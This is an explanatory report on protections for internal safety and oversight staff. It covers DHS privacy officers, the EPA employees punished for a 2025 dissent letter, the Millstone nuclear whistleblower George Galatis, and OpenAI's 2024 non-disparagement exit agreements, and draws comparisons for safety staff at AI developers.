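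Events after Kelly's resignation support the view that people mattered as much as the statute. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, moved authority over privacy to a central policy office. The privacy post then stayed empty for ten months before going to Hugo Teufel, who was less assertive about the office's powers and had weaker ties to privacy professionals outside government.

Bamberger and Mulligan wanted Congress to make the officer's independence depend less on personalities, though they acknowledged that independence can conflict with close involvement in the agency's work. Congress partly did so in a 2007 security law, which gave the officer investigative powers and required the officer to send reports to Congress without the secretary or the budget office changing them first. In January 2008, the Justice Department advised that the executive branch could still review those reports.

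### Privacy offices since 2008

Most agencies have kept an arrangement like the State Department's. GAO's *Privacy* (2022) reports that most of the senior privacy officials at 24 large agencies had other primary duties, such as managing information technology. Twenty-one of the agencies said they had trouble getting enough resources, and 20 had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies. Agencies did not always begin assessments early enough to affect decisions, and some privacy offices did not know about every system that held personal data.

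GAO suggested that Congress consider a law requiring a dedicated senior privacy official at each agency that lacked one. The budget office's privacy staff thought this would help. But GAO based its findings on written policies, a survey and interviews. It did not test whether agencies with such an official made different decisions about technology.

Lawsuits over missing assessments have had mixed results. EPIC says one of its suits led a presidential commission to suspend its collection of state voter data in 2017 and later delete what it had, although the courts refused to order a halt. EPIC also sued over a planned citizenship question in the 2020 census, but the D.C. Circuit ordered that case dismissed in 2019 because EPIC had not shown that the lack of an assessment injured its members. A plaintiff who cannot show a personal injury therefore has little chance of enforcing the assessment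 requirement.

In 2026 the Justice Department collected voter rolls from 17 states and planned to share them with Homeland Security. By April the Justice Department had not published a privacy assessment, and one of its privacy officers, who declined to comment, had recently resigned, according to NPR's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026).

Homeland Security completed 24 new assessments in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026, according to FedScoop's March 2026 article *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show*. The count covers only four categories of assessments that were still active, and a partial government shutdown had begun in February. But the department was expanding its surveillance technology at the time, so a lack of new systems probably doesn't explain the decline.

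The department has also acted against staff who do this kind of work. In March 2025 it sent layoff notices to nearly all the employees of three internal oversight offices other than the privacy office, according to WOLA's *Denouncing into the Void*. JURIST's *Trump administration confirms Department of Homeland Security oversight office cuts* quotes a spokesperson as saying that such offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations". A year later, FedScoop relayed a report in *Wired* that the department had ousted privacy officers who objected to the mislabelling of government records, which would have blocked the records' release to the public.

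The privacy office was still approving some assessments in the summer of 2026. One covered Helix, a Secret Service system that combines surveillance video, facial recognition and licence-plate data around sites such as the White House. FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* reports that the Secret Service did not directly answer a question about when it first used Helix, and that a spokesperson said the system was not necessarily new. The assessment may therefore have come after the decision it was supposed to inform. It states that Helix could produce false matches, but most of its safeguards are internal, such as training and access limits. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the assessment "valuable as a disclosure, but pretty weak as an actual check".

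Homeland Security revised its internal policy on AI in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure only that it "complies" with them. The older wording echoes the 2002 statute, which the department cannot amend by itself. The new policy also lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Bowman objected that the privacy office does not have to review waivers independently.

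## The EPA dissent letter of 2025 and what civil service protection was worth

Civil service tenure is the clearest advantage a government analyst has over a safety researcher at an AI company. Events at the EPA in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much protection it provides. The agency punished employees who signed an open letter against its leadership, and it dismissed 15 to 20 of them after one of its lawyers advised against any action. Six of the career staff appealed, and their appeals were still pending in May 2026. By that autumn, there was no report that any of them had been reinstated.

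Signing the letter was not part of anyone's assigned work, so the case offers little evidence about the authority of internal safety advocates. But some of the signers assessed harm as part of their jobs. One employee the EPA fired had worked on a database that regulators use to judge the risks of thousands of chemicals. The rules that were supposed to protect him also apply when a manager dislikes a scientist's findings.

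### From the letter to the dismissals

The EPA employees' *Declaration of Dissent* (2025) went to the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, and to members of Congress on 30 June 2025. The signers opposed what they called "harmful deregulation" and accused the agency's leaders of contradicting its own scientific assessments, dismantling its research office and promoting a "culture of fear". They stated that they had written it in a personal capacity, on their own time and without agency resources.

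About 270 current and former staff signed the letter, according to the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees signed, most of them anonymously. On 3 July the EPA put 139 named signers on paid leave, and the number later rose to nearly 150. The agency searched their work computers and email accounts and made them answer a survey about whether they had used government equipment to view or sign the letter.

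The punishments began on 29 August, when the EPA fired at least five people, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Fires Some Staffers Who Signed Letter Critical of Leadership* (2025). At least ten tenured employees received notices of proposed removal, and the agency dismissed most of them in early October. Many others served two-week suspensions without pay, and some got only a letter of reprimand.

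The EPA has declined to say how many employees it disciplined over the letter. The American Federation of Government Employees, the agency's largest union, estimates that the EPA removed nine career employees, fired six probationary ones and suspended more than 50. The union had earlier estimated about 100 suspensions, as Lee reported in *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). Members of Congress who oppose the firings report more dismissals. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) count at least 16, and Van Hollen's office counts 20, including seven probationary employees.

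Zeldin said the letter was full of misinformation and that employees had signed it using their official titles. The agency announced a "zero-tolerance policy" for staff who were "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging, and undercutting" the administration's agenda. But the formal charge was "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee", a much vaguer offence.

The EPA (2025) sent one removal notice to an employee who had a "Distinguished" performance rating and no disciplinary record. The agency faulted the employee for not supplying "sufficient empirical or statistical data" to support the letter's claims about public health, and counted the employee's refusal to take responsibility as another reason for dismissal.

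### The advice that Zeldin's deputies received

Two officials had told the agency that the signers had done nothing wrong. Justina Fugh, the head of the ethics office, wrote on 1 July that they were "simply exercising their first amendment rights". Bogardus reported in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'* (2026) that a senior official who saw one of her emails replied, "we are standing down for now". The next day Nathanael Nichols, an assistant general counsel specialising in employment law, advised against any personnel action because the letter was "likely protected speech". Several political appointees had received his advice by that evening, and the EPA put the signers on leave the following afternoon.

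Nichols's email became public only because the EPA blacked it out in one release under the Freedom of Information Act but mistakenly left it readable in another. The agency's press office called the email preliminary advice from a staff lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit, and said it did not predict that the agency would lose. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning*, also quotes Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an outside employment lawyer, who pointed out that the agency's leaders may never have read the email or may have had other advice. Zeldin told a House committee in April 2026 that he had acted "on the advice of counsel", but he has not published that advice.

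### How the government removes a career employee

A tenured employee's thirty days' notice starts when the agency sends a notice of proposed removal, which must give specific reasons. The employee has at least seven days to answer, orally and in writing, and may use a lawyer. A manager then issues a written decision.

The employee can appeal within 30 days to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which works much like a court for federal staff. An administrative judge holds a hearing, where the agency must prove the charge, show that the dismissal serves the "efficiency of the service", and defend the penalty as reasonable. The losing side can ask the Board's presidentially appointed members to review the ruling, and the employee can then go to a federal appeals court, usually the Federal Circuit.

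Six of the removed EPA employees appealed in December 2025. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group that helps represent them, lists their arguments in *EPA Employees Challenge Firings for Signing Dissent Letter* (2025). The employees argue, among other things, that the firings violated their right to free speech, retaliated against them for their perceived political affiliation, and were far harsher than the penalties other signers received.

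Most of the punished signers could not appeal to the Board, because the law does not allow appeals of suspensions of 14 days or less. A union could once have filed a grievance, but the EPA had ended most of its union contracts after President Trump stripped two-thirds of the federal workforce of bargaining rights. The union has since sued, alleging that the EPA ended its contract partly to make the signers easier to discipline, as Wagner (2026) reports in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*.

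Probationary employees, who are usually in their first year, have almost no right to appeal to the Board. Seven former employees who sued in the summer of 2026 argue that this is why the EPA picked them to fire. The evidence in *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* (Kaeding, 2026) fits that claim but doesn't prove it. The agency fired two biologists from its laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, soon after strong performance reviews, while most tenured signers of the letter kept their jobs.

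| Group | Penalty | Where they could challenge it | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed career staff | Dismissal after notice and reply | The Board | Six appeals pending in May |
| Suspended career staff | Two weeks without pay | Office of Special Counsel, then the Board | Lawyers were filing complaints in April |
| Probationary staff | Immediate dismissal | Office of Special Counsel or a federal court | Seven former employees sued in the summer |

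The Board can also be very slow. From January 2017 to March 2022, and again for much of 2025, it had too few members to decide cases, although its administrative judges kept working. In August 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled in *Guttenberg v. DHS* (Bissoon, 2026), which concerned another dismissal for conduct unbecoming. The employee had first appealed to the Board in fiscal year 2023.

More seriously, the Board has begun to doubt its own power. In a case about dismissed immigration judges, the MSPB held that the president's Article II authority overrode their job protections and left the Board without jurisdiction. The two members who decided the case, both Republicans, relied on the judges' status as "inferior officers" with significant authority, so the ruling does not obviously apply to a biologist. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit took the rare step of agreeing to hear a challenge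 to such firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, rejected the administration's theory in another case, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

### Why policy disagreement is a weak whistleblower claim

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars federal agencies from punishing employees for protected disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The information doesn't have to be secret, and the employee may take it to a manager, to Congress or, in most cases, to the press.

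An employee who has suffered retaliation normally complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that investigates such cases. The Office can negotiate a remedy or take the case to the Board. If it closes the complaint, or 120 days pass without a result, the employee can go to the Board without the Office. Employees who can appeal directly to the Board, such as the six from the EPA, can raise retaliation there from the start.

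The employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure. The EPA might struggle to meet this demanding standard because it punished people expressly for signing the letter.

The harder part is showing that the letter was a protected disclosure. Since 2012 the Act has excluded communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. A toxicologist who writes that the EPA should not cut its research budget is disagreeing with a policy, but would have a much stronger claim to protection after writing that a particular rule will expose people to a dose that the EPA's own study found harmful. Much of the letter was policy disagreement. It also made some allegations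 of illegality, including that agency press releases broke the limits on partisan activity. To protect such allegations, the Act requires only a reasonable belief, not the "empirical or statistical data" that the EPA demanded in the removal notice.

House Democrats argued from the start that the signers were whistleblowers. By April 2026 the signers' lawyers had filed 15 complaints with the Office of Special Counsel and planned many more. The two Duluth biologists filed complaints in December 2025 that were still under investigation in July 2026, well past the 120 days.

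### Open letters, official memos and the First Amendment

The signers' stronger claim is probably free speech. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court sided with a teacher whom a school board had fired for writing to a newspaper about the board's spending. Courts now ask whether a public employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, and then weigh the speech against the employer's interest in running an efficient service.

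Nichols thought the letter passed. He also cited *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), in which the Court said that private speech poses little danger to an agency if the employee has no "confidential, policymaking, or public contact role". Nichols's email is reproduced at length in the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Complaint* (2026), filed for a drinking-water expert whom the EPA dropped from an advisory council. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) reports that the EPA later justified removing career staff by saying they held "public-facing" jobs. The reason may have been sincere, but it is also the obvious way around *Rankin*. The employees who appealed included a biologist and an epidemiologist.

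The law gives public employees much less protection when they object as part of their job. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo to his superiors arguing that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements, and he said they punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An EPA scientist therefore has some constitutional protection when signing an open letter at home, but none when writing a risk assessment for the agency.

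This result is odd for internal safety advocates, whose most useful warnings are usually in their official work. The Whistleblower Protection Act fills part of the gap because it covers disclosures made in the normal course of an employee's duties, though employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing face an extra burden of proof. The First Amendment does not restrict private employers, so staff at an AI developer depend on their contracts and on statutes, including a few recent state laws.

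### How often whistleblowers win

Federal whistleblowers won three of the roughly 230 cases that the Federal Circuit decided on the merits between October 1994 and May 2012, according to the Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers. This record understates their chances, since nearly all of them had already lost before the Merit Systems Protection Board and stronger cases often settle. But Congress concluded that the court had also read the Whistleblower Protection Act too narrowly. In 2012 it broadened the definition of a disclosure and let whistleblowers appeal to other circuits.

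The Office of Special Counsel receives cases at an earlier stage. In the 2015 fiscal year it took in about 4,000 complaints of prohibited personnel practices and obtained fewer than 300 "favorable actions", such as a settlement or the reversal of a suspension. That is at most 7 or 8 per cent, although many complaints did not involve whistleblowing and some concerned matters the Office could not pursue.

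Neither figure is a good forecast for the EPA staff. Their case is unusual because the agency's own lawyer agreed with them in writing. But Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in 2025. In June 2026 its acting head was Jamieson Greer, whom Trump had also appointed US trade representative.

### Schedule Policy/Career and the argument about obstruction

The administration also wants to remove tenure from many career staff who work on policy. An executive order of January 2025 created Schedule Policy/Career, a revival of the "Schedule F" category that Trump introduced in 2020 and Biden abolished. The new category covers career posts that influence policy, potentially including analysts who help write regulations. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts,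 or 2 per cent of the federal workforce.

Employees in these posts would have no right to a notice period, a reply or an appeal to the Board. They would also lose access to the Office of Special Counsel, because the whistleblower statute excludes policy-making posts. The rule instead requires agencies to set up their own protections and forbids political loyalty tests, so the employer must enforce the limits on itself. Unions sued over the order within days of its signing in 2025. The rule took effect in March 2026, but posts move only when the president orders each transfer.

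The administration argues that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and that a civil servant who is hard to remove can delay or quietly weaken a lawful policy. The EPA's press office applied this argument to the letter, saying that the agency "cannot fulfill its mission" while staff undermine or misrepresent its agenda. *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue* (Lucas, 2026) called the lawsuits another case of "federal bureaucrats challenging elected leaders".

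The concern is legitimate, since removing a tenured employee takes months and many managers don't try. But tenure has never prevented dismissal for refusing a lawful order. The signers are also a weak example of obstruction. According to the two Duluth biologists' lawsuit, the EPA's investigation found that they had not used work resources and that signing had not interfered with their jobs. Congress, which voters also elect, wrote both the tenure rules and the environmental laws that the signers accused Zeldin of neglecting. Removing tenure would also let managers dismiss analysts for unwelcome assessments, so analysts may change their assessments without being asked.

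### What tenure bought the signers

The probationary employees whom the EPA fired on 29 August had spent eight weeks on paid leave. Career employees who got a notice of proposed removal that day kept their jobs for about five weeks longer. The notice period therefore gave them roughly a month's salary and a chance to answer the charge, which the agency upheld. They also gained a right to a hearing, at which the EPA would have to justify the removals and could be ordered to reinstate the employees. The union was still waiting for that hearing in April 2026.

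Tenure may have done more for the people who kept their jobs. According to the union, the EPA dismissed nine of the about 130 career staff it had put on leave. Some managers probably expected a removal to be hard to defend before the Board and chose a suspension they would not have to defend there. Outsiders cannot test this without knowing how many probationary employees signed the letter and kept their jobs.

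The leaders of each agency seem to have mattered more than the rules. Employees at NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health signed similar letters under the same civil service law, and almost none were penalized. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency kept more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. The same law slowed Zeldin but did not stop him, and by the union's estimate the delay had cost the EPA about $2 million in wasted staff time by early September 2025. A private employer could have dismissed at-will staff on 3 July and stopped paying them the same day.

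## Millstone nuclear station: a private employer under a licensing regulator

Northeast Utilities, a New England electricity company, ran three reactors at the Millstone nuclear station in Waterford, Connecticut, under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 one of its engineers, George Galatis, objected to how the company refuelled the oldest reactor. By the end of March 1996 the company had shut all three, and the Commission did not allow any of them to restart until June 1998. One condition for restarting was that employees could report safety problems without fear of retaliation. The shutdown cost at least $1 billion, and Galatis left the industry.

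### The fuel pool at Unit 1

When a plant refuels, operators move used fuel from the reactor into a deep pool of water, which carries away the heat the fuel still gives off. That heat falls quickly after the reactor stops, so the pool needs less cooling if the operators wait. The safety analysis report for Unit 1, which was part of the basis for its licence, assumed that the company would normally move a third of the fuel after waiting 150 hours. Moving all the fuel was the "abnormal" case and required a wait of 250 hours. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), the company started moving all the fuel too early in ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991, and in seven of them it waited less than 150 hours.

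Galatis also found that the company had analysed the failure of the wrong cooling system. Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, a cover story from March 1996, recounts how he warned a colleague, George Betancourt, that the pool could boil if the main system failed while the pool held the whole core. Betancourt agreed, but told Galatis that reporting it would make him "dogmeat". Supervisors denied the problem for 18 months, and the consultants they hired to prove Galatis wrong eventually agreed with him.

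Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* reports that the early starts saved two weeks of downtime when replacement power cost $500,000 a day, which comes to about $7 million. Time reported that employees who held up production could also lose part of their bonuses, although the company said it had separate bonuses for raising safety issues.

The company told the Commission in October 1993 that the pool might have exceeded its temperature limit, but described a hypothetical case and left out the dates of at least seven early starts. Galatis went to the Commission himself in April 1994. After waiting for months, he sent a letter listing 16 problems. He says the company then lowered his performance rating, sent his personnel file to its lawyers and offered to move him out of the nuclear group. Eric DeBarba, a vice president, told Time that he was unaware of any harassment.

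### From the petition to the shutdown

The Commission's rules allow anyone to petition it to act against a licence holder. On 21 August 1995, Galatis and We the People, a small group that supported nuclear whistleblowers, filed a petition. They asked the Commission to suspend Unit 1's licence until the plant complied with its terms, punish the company for false statements, and refuse a pending licence amendment on moving the whole core. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* quoted a federal official who thought this might be the first time a utility employee had sought government help to close a plant he helped oversee.

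In October the Commission replied that the petition procedure did not cover the request about the amendment, and two weeks later it granted the amendment. Meanwhile, a senior manager had warned staff that "experienced antinuclear activists" wanted to eliminate 2,500 jobs. According to Time, one colleague told Galatis that he was taking food from the colleague's daughter.

But the petition had also reached people who could put pressure on the Commission. Connecticut politicians asked about the plant's safety, and the Commission's inspector general, its internal investigator, examined how it had supervised Unit 1. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1995) conceded that it should have looked at the refuelling sooner. On 13 December the Commission told the company to explain, before restarting Unit 1, how it would keep to its licence. Time reported that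 a week later a Millstone manager emailed colleagues to "expect no regulatory relief".

The company shut down each reactor itself. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a staff paper for the commissioners, explains why.

| Reactor | Shut down | Immediate reason | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 November 1995 | Planned refuelling | Never; the company announced its closure in July 1998 |
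| Unit 2 | 20 February 1996 | Debris could have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system | 1999, after about three years |
| Unit 3 | 30 March 1996 | Valves that seal the containment building did not meet requirements | July 1998, after about 27 months |

Only the first of these shutdowns was routine, and the Commission prolonged all three by withholding permission to restart. In January 1996 it put the reactors on its watch list of troubled plants, and in June it moved them to a category in which a restart needs the commissioners' approval. According to the Commission, following up Galatis's complaint about the fuel pool helped uncover the much wider problem that the plants did not match their approved designs. The company's engineers listed more than 5,000 items to deal with at Unit 1.

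The watch listing and the shutdown of Unit 2 came before *Time* published its cover story on 4 March 1996, so the story cannot have caused them. It may well have made it harder for the Commission to be lenient afterwards. The petition and the inspector general's inquiry probably did more to get the Commission to act.

### The order on employee concerns

In August 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Northeast Nuclear Energy Company to hire an outside contractor to check that the Millstone plants matched their designs. A second order, on 24 October, dealt with how managers treated staff. The Commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) notes that the Commission had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone. The company's own reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees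 who raised safety concerns. The company already had a programme to handle these concerns, but its executives had not supported it.

Before restarting any reactor, the company had to carry out a plan for resolving employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to pay for an outside overseer approved by the Commission. The overseer's staff would have free access to the site and could investigate alleged harassment. At least quarterly, they would report to the Commission and the company at the same time, so managers could not edit a report before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation.

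The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included people who had run or advised on similar programmes at other plants. Commission staff interviewed each member by telephone and required sworn statements that they were financially independent of the company. Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It asked workers whether they were willing to raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to handle them properly. It also read case files and watched how managers dealt with disputes.

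From this evidence it graded 12 attributes of a strong safety culture on a colour scale from red to green, with three grades of yellow in between. Red or the lowest yellow was unacceptable for a restart. Little Harbor then used the grades to judge four criteria that the company had proposed:

- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- management evaluated and resolved them effectively;
- the employee concerns programme dealt with those that employees could not settle elsewhere;
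- line managers found and corrected the parts of the site where people were afraid to speak.

The programme grew from three or four full-time staff to about 25. A panel of employees monitored it and had to approve the restart. The company set up a board to check proposed dismissals, demotions and other serious discipline for signs of retaliation. It did this after it disciplined two contractors in the summer of 1997, when Little Harbor was already at work, and had to reverse the decision.

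Some of the measurements are hard to interpret. The Commission received 74 allegations about Millstone in 1997, up from 71 in 1996 and more than about any other nuclear site. Over the same period, the concerns that employees took to the company itself rose from 96 to 199. Callan took this as a sign that employees trusted the company to deal with their concerns, which is plausible, but a worsening plant could produce the same figures. The company also cut its list of problem areas from 33 to nine, partly because it had stopped counting new ones that it caught early.

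The commissioners authorised Unit 3's restart in June 1998 but kept Little Harbor in place until March 1999. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended ending the oversight while acknowledging "some fragility" in the new arrangements. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for Northeast for 12 months afterwards, so that it would have no reason to go easy on Northeast to win future work. Northeast now wanted to keep Little Harbor on for periodic reviews, and the Commission's staff had no objection to dropping the bar. The staff considered Little Harbor's work suitably critical, and some local residents wanted it to stay. However, an overseer that expects the bar to be dropped has a reason to be lenient with the company it oversees.

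### The rules behind the order

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers from retaliation for raising safety concerns, even if they raise them only with their own manager. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The worker and the employer must each prove the same things as under the Whistleblower Protection Act. If the department takes more than a year to decide, the worker can go to federal court.

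The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits the same retaliation but lets the Commission punish the employer. According to the Commission's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), an independent review of three sets of complaints, the Commission must establish that the employee raised a nuclear safety concern, the employer knew about it, the employer took some action against the employee, and the concern was a reason for that action. The rule also forbids employment and settlement agreements that discourage employees from taking concerns to the Commission.

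One complaint came from an engineering supervisor at Unit 2. He reported that his boss had threatened to fire him and a subordinate if work on a safety system delayed the restart, and the company dismissed him about nine months later. The reviewers concluded that the stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext. They also found retaliation against two supervisors the company had demoted in 1993. They did not find enough evidence of retaliation against three employees laid off in January 1996. Colleagues of the three confirmed weaknesses in their work. The company had destroyed the score sheets of the employees it kept, so the reviewers could not compare the scores of the two groups.

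The licence was the strongest of these tools. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission can demand information from a licence holder, impose conditions, and suspend or revoke the licence. The Commission never formally suspended Millstone's licences, because the reactors were already shut down and it could refuse to let them restart.

The fines were small in comparison. In December 1997 the Commission fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million for violations at all three units. Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends 2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations* described the fine as the agency's largest ever, but it equalled the cost of about four days of replacement power. In 1999 the Commission cited the company for three acts of retaliation but did not fine it, because the company had since changed its practices. That September, subsidiaries of Northeast Utilities pleaded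 guilty to federal felonies and agreed to pay $10 million. The charges concerned water pollution and false records of operator training, and did not involve the fuel pool or the whistleblowers.

A frontier developer needs no federal licence to release a model, so its safety staff cannot ask a regulator to refuse one. They also have no fixed standard to cite, because the developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it. Galatis could cite the 250-hour figure in a document that the company had filed with its regulator. No federal law protects AI safety staff in particular as section 211 protects nuclear workers, and no federal agency can punish a developer for retaliating against them as the Commission can under its employee protection rule. The state laws that cover some AI safety staff are much newer and do not make the release of a model depend on how the developer treats its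 staff.

### A regulator that already knew

Northeast Utilities held a licence for Unit 1 throughout the two decades in which it moved fuel too early. The inspector general found that the Commission's regional staff knew the company was moving the whole core, but they said they had not realised that this differed from the normal procedure in the safety analysis report. Headquarters staff missed chances to evaluate the practice. The inspector general told Time magazine that "the agency completely failed", though he found no evidence of a conspiracy.

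The Commission was also slow to enforce its rule on retaliation. Its staff had decided not to act against the company and one of the company's senior executives over the dismissals. The Commission ordered the independent review of the complaints only after its inspector general had questioned that decision, according to a Commission press release. The company's licence therefore gave Galatis leverage only once others, including the inspector general and members of Congress, were watching the regulator.

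Galatis was also partly wrong about the law. The Commission concluded in 1999 that the company was allowed to move the whole core routinely. The Commission had known about this practice since at least 1988 and encouraged it as a way to reduce other risks during a shutdown. The company did commit violations by starting the moves early, running a second cooling system without written procedures, and giving the Commission incomplete information. The pool never exceeded its temperature limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999) therefore describes his petition as "partially granted".

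Most of the refuellings had produced more heat than the pool's own cooling system could remove, so safety depended on the improvised arrangement, and the dispute was about more than paperwork. Part of the $1 billion also went towards repairing many unrelated defects, including the valves at Units 2 and 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveyed other plants and announced that nine sites, with 15 reactors between them, had to change either their refuelling practice or the documents behind their licences.

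None of this restored Galatis's career. He signed a severance agreement in 1996, the year of the order, and by 2000 he was studying to become a pastor. "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't," he told Time. The company had fired Donald Del Core, a technician, in 1991 after he complained about safety. He received a settlement but never found another nuclear job, despite more than 250 applications. But Paul Blanch, another earlier whistleblower, was back at Northeast Utilities by March 1998, while the Commission was still deciding whether to let Unit 3 restart.

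## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024: secrecy, equity and overruled safety work

In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A nuclear plant operator may not make employees sign an agreement that discourages them from taking concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but AI developers had no such regulator. OpenAI withdrew the threat to their shares within a week of the first press report. Its staff, like those at its rivals, still work under confidentiality terms and receive much of their pay in equity.

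### What departing employees had to sign

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She reported that the agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares or similar units they had earned by staying long enough and would normally keep after leaving.

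A 2024 forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, reproduces parts of the contract. A signer who broke it was liable "for all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements since 2017. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the post interpreted a ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships too broadly. The post took the ban to cover almost anything that might harm the company, while Hilton thought it only stopped people from stealing those relationships.

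In a second report, Vox published leaked company documents. One letter told departing staff that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Other documents let OpenAI block former employees from selling their equity. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, being blocked from selling could hurt almost as much as losing the equity. A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

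### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in 2024 with vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). If he signed the exit agreement, he would keep the equity but could never again criticise the company without risking a claim for damages. If he refused, OpenAI's paperwork allowed it to cancel the equity. OpenAI could also let him keep the equity but bar him from the occasional sales in which staff sold their units for cash. He refused without knowing whether he would lose the money.

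By refusing, Kokotajlo risked $2 million for the right to give his opinion of OpenAI. But he was still bound by the confidentiality terms that staff accept when they join, so he could not describe what he had seen at work or publish internal evidence to support his opinion. When he and others went public in June, his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that these confidentiality agreements may explain why the charges seemed so thin.

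### Altman's account and the release of former staff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day after the first report. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he "did not know this was happening".

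The leaked documents made this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed the equity, which included powers to cancel it or block its sale. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is harder to excuse because he had signed a letter stating the 60-day demand in one plain sentence. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. The company had therefore known about the provision for several weeks before Piper's report but had not told former staff that they could ignore the threat.

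On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. This covered Kokotajlo. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released most former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. People who could negotiate one were probably more senior than most, so the exception may have covered some of the best-informed former staff.

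OpenAI also released former employees on inconsistent terms. Some learned that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while at least one was released only from the bans on criticism and on soliciting staff or business. This left the ban on mentioning the agreement in place, and one former employee asked the company for permission before acknowledging the agreement in public.

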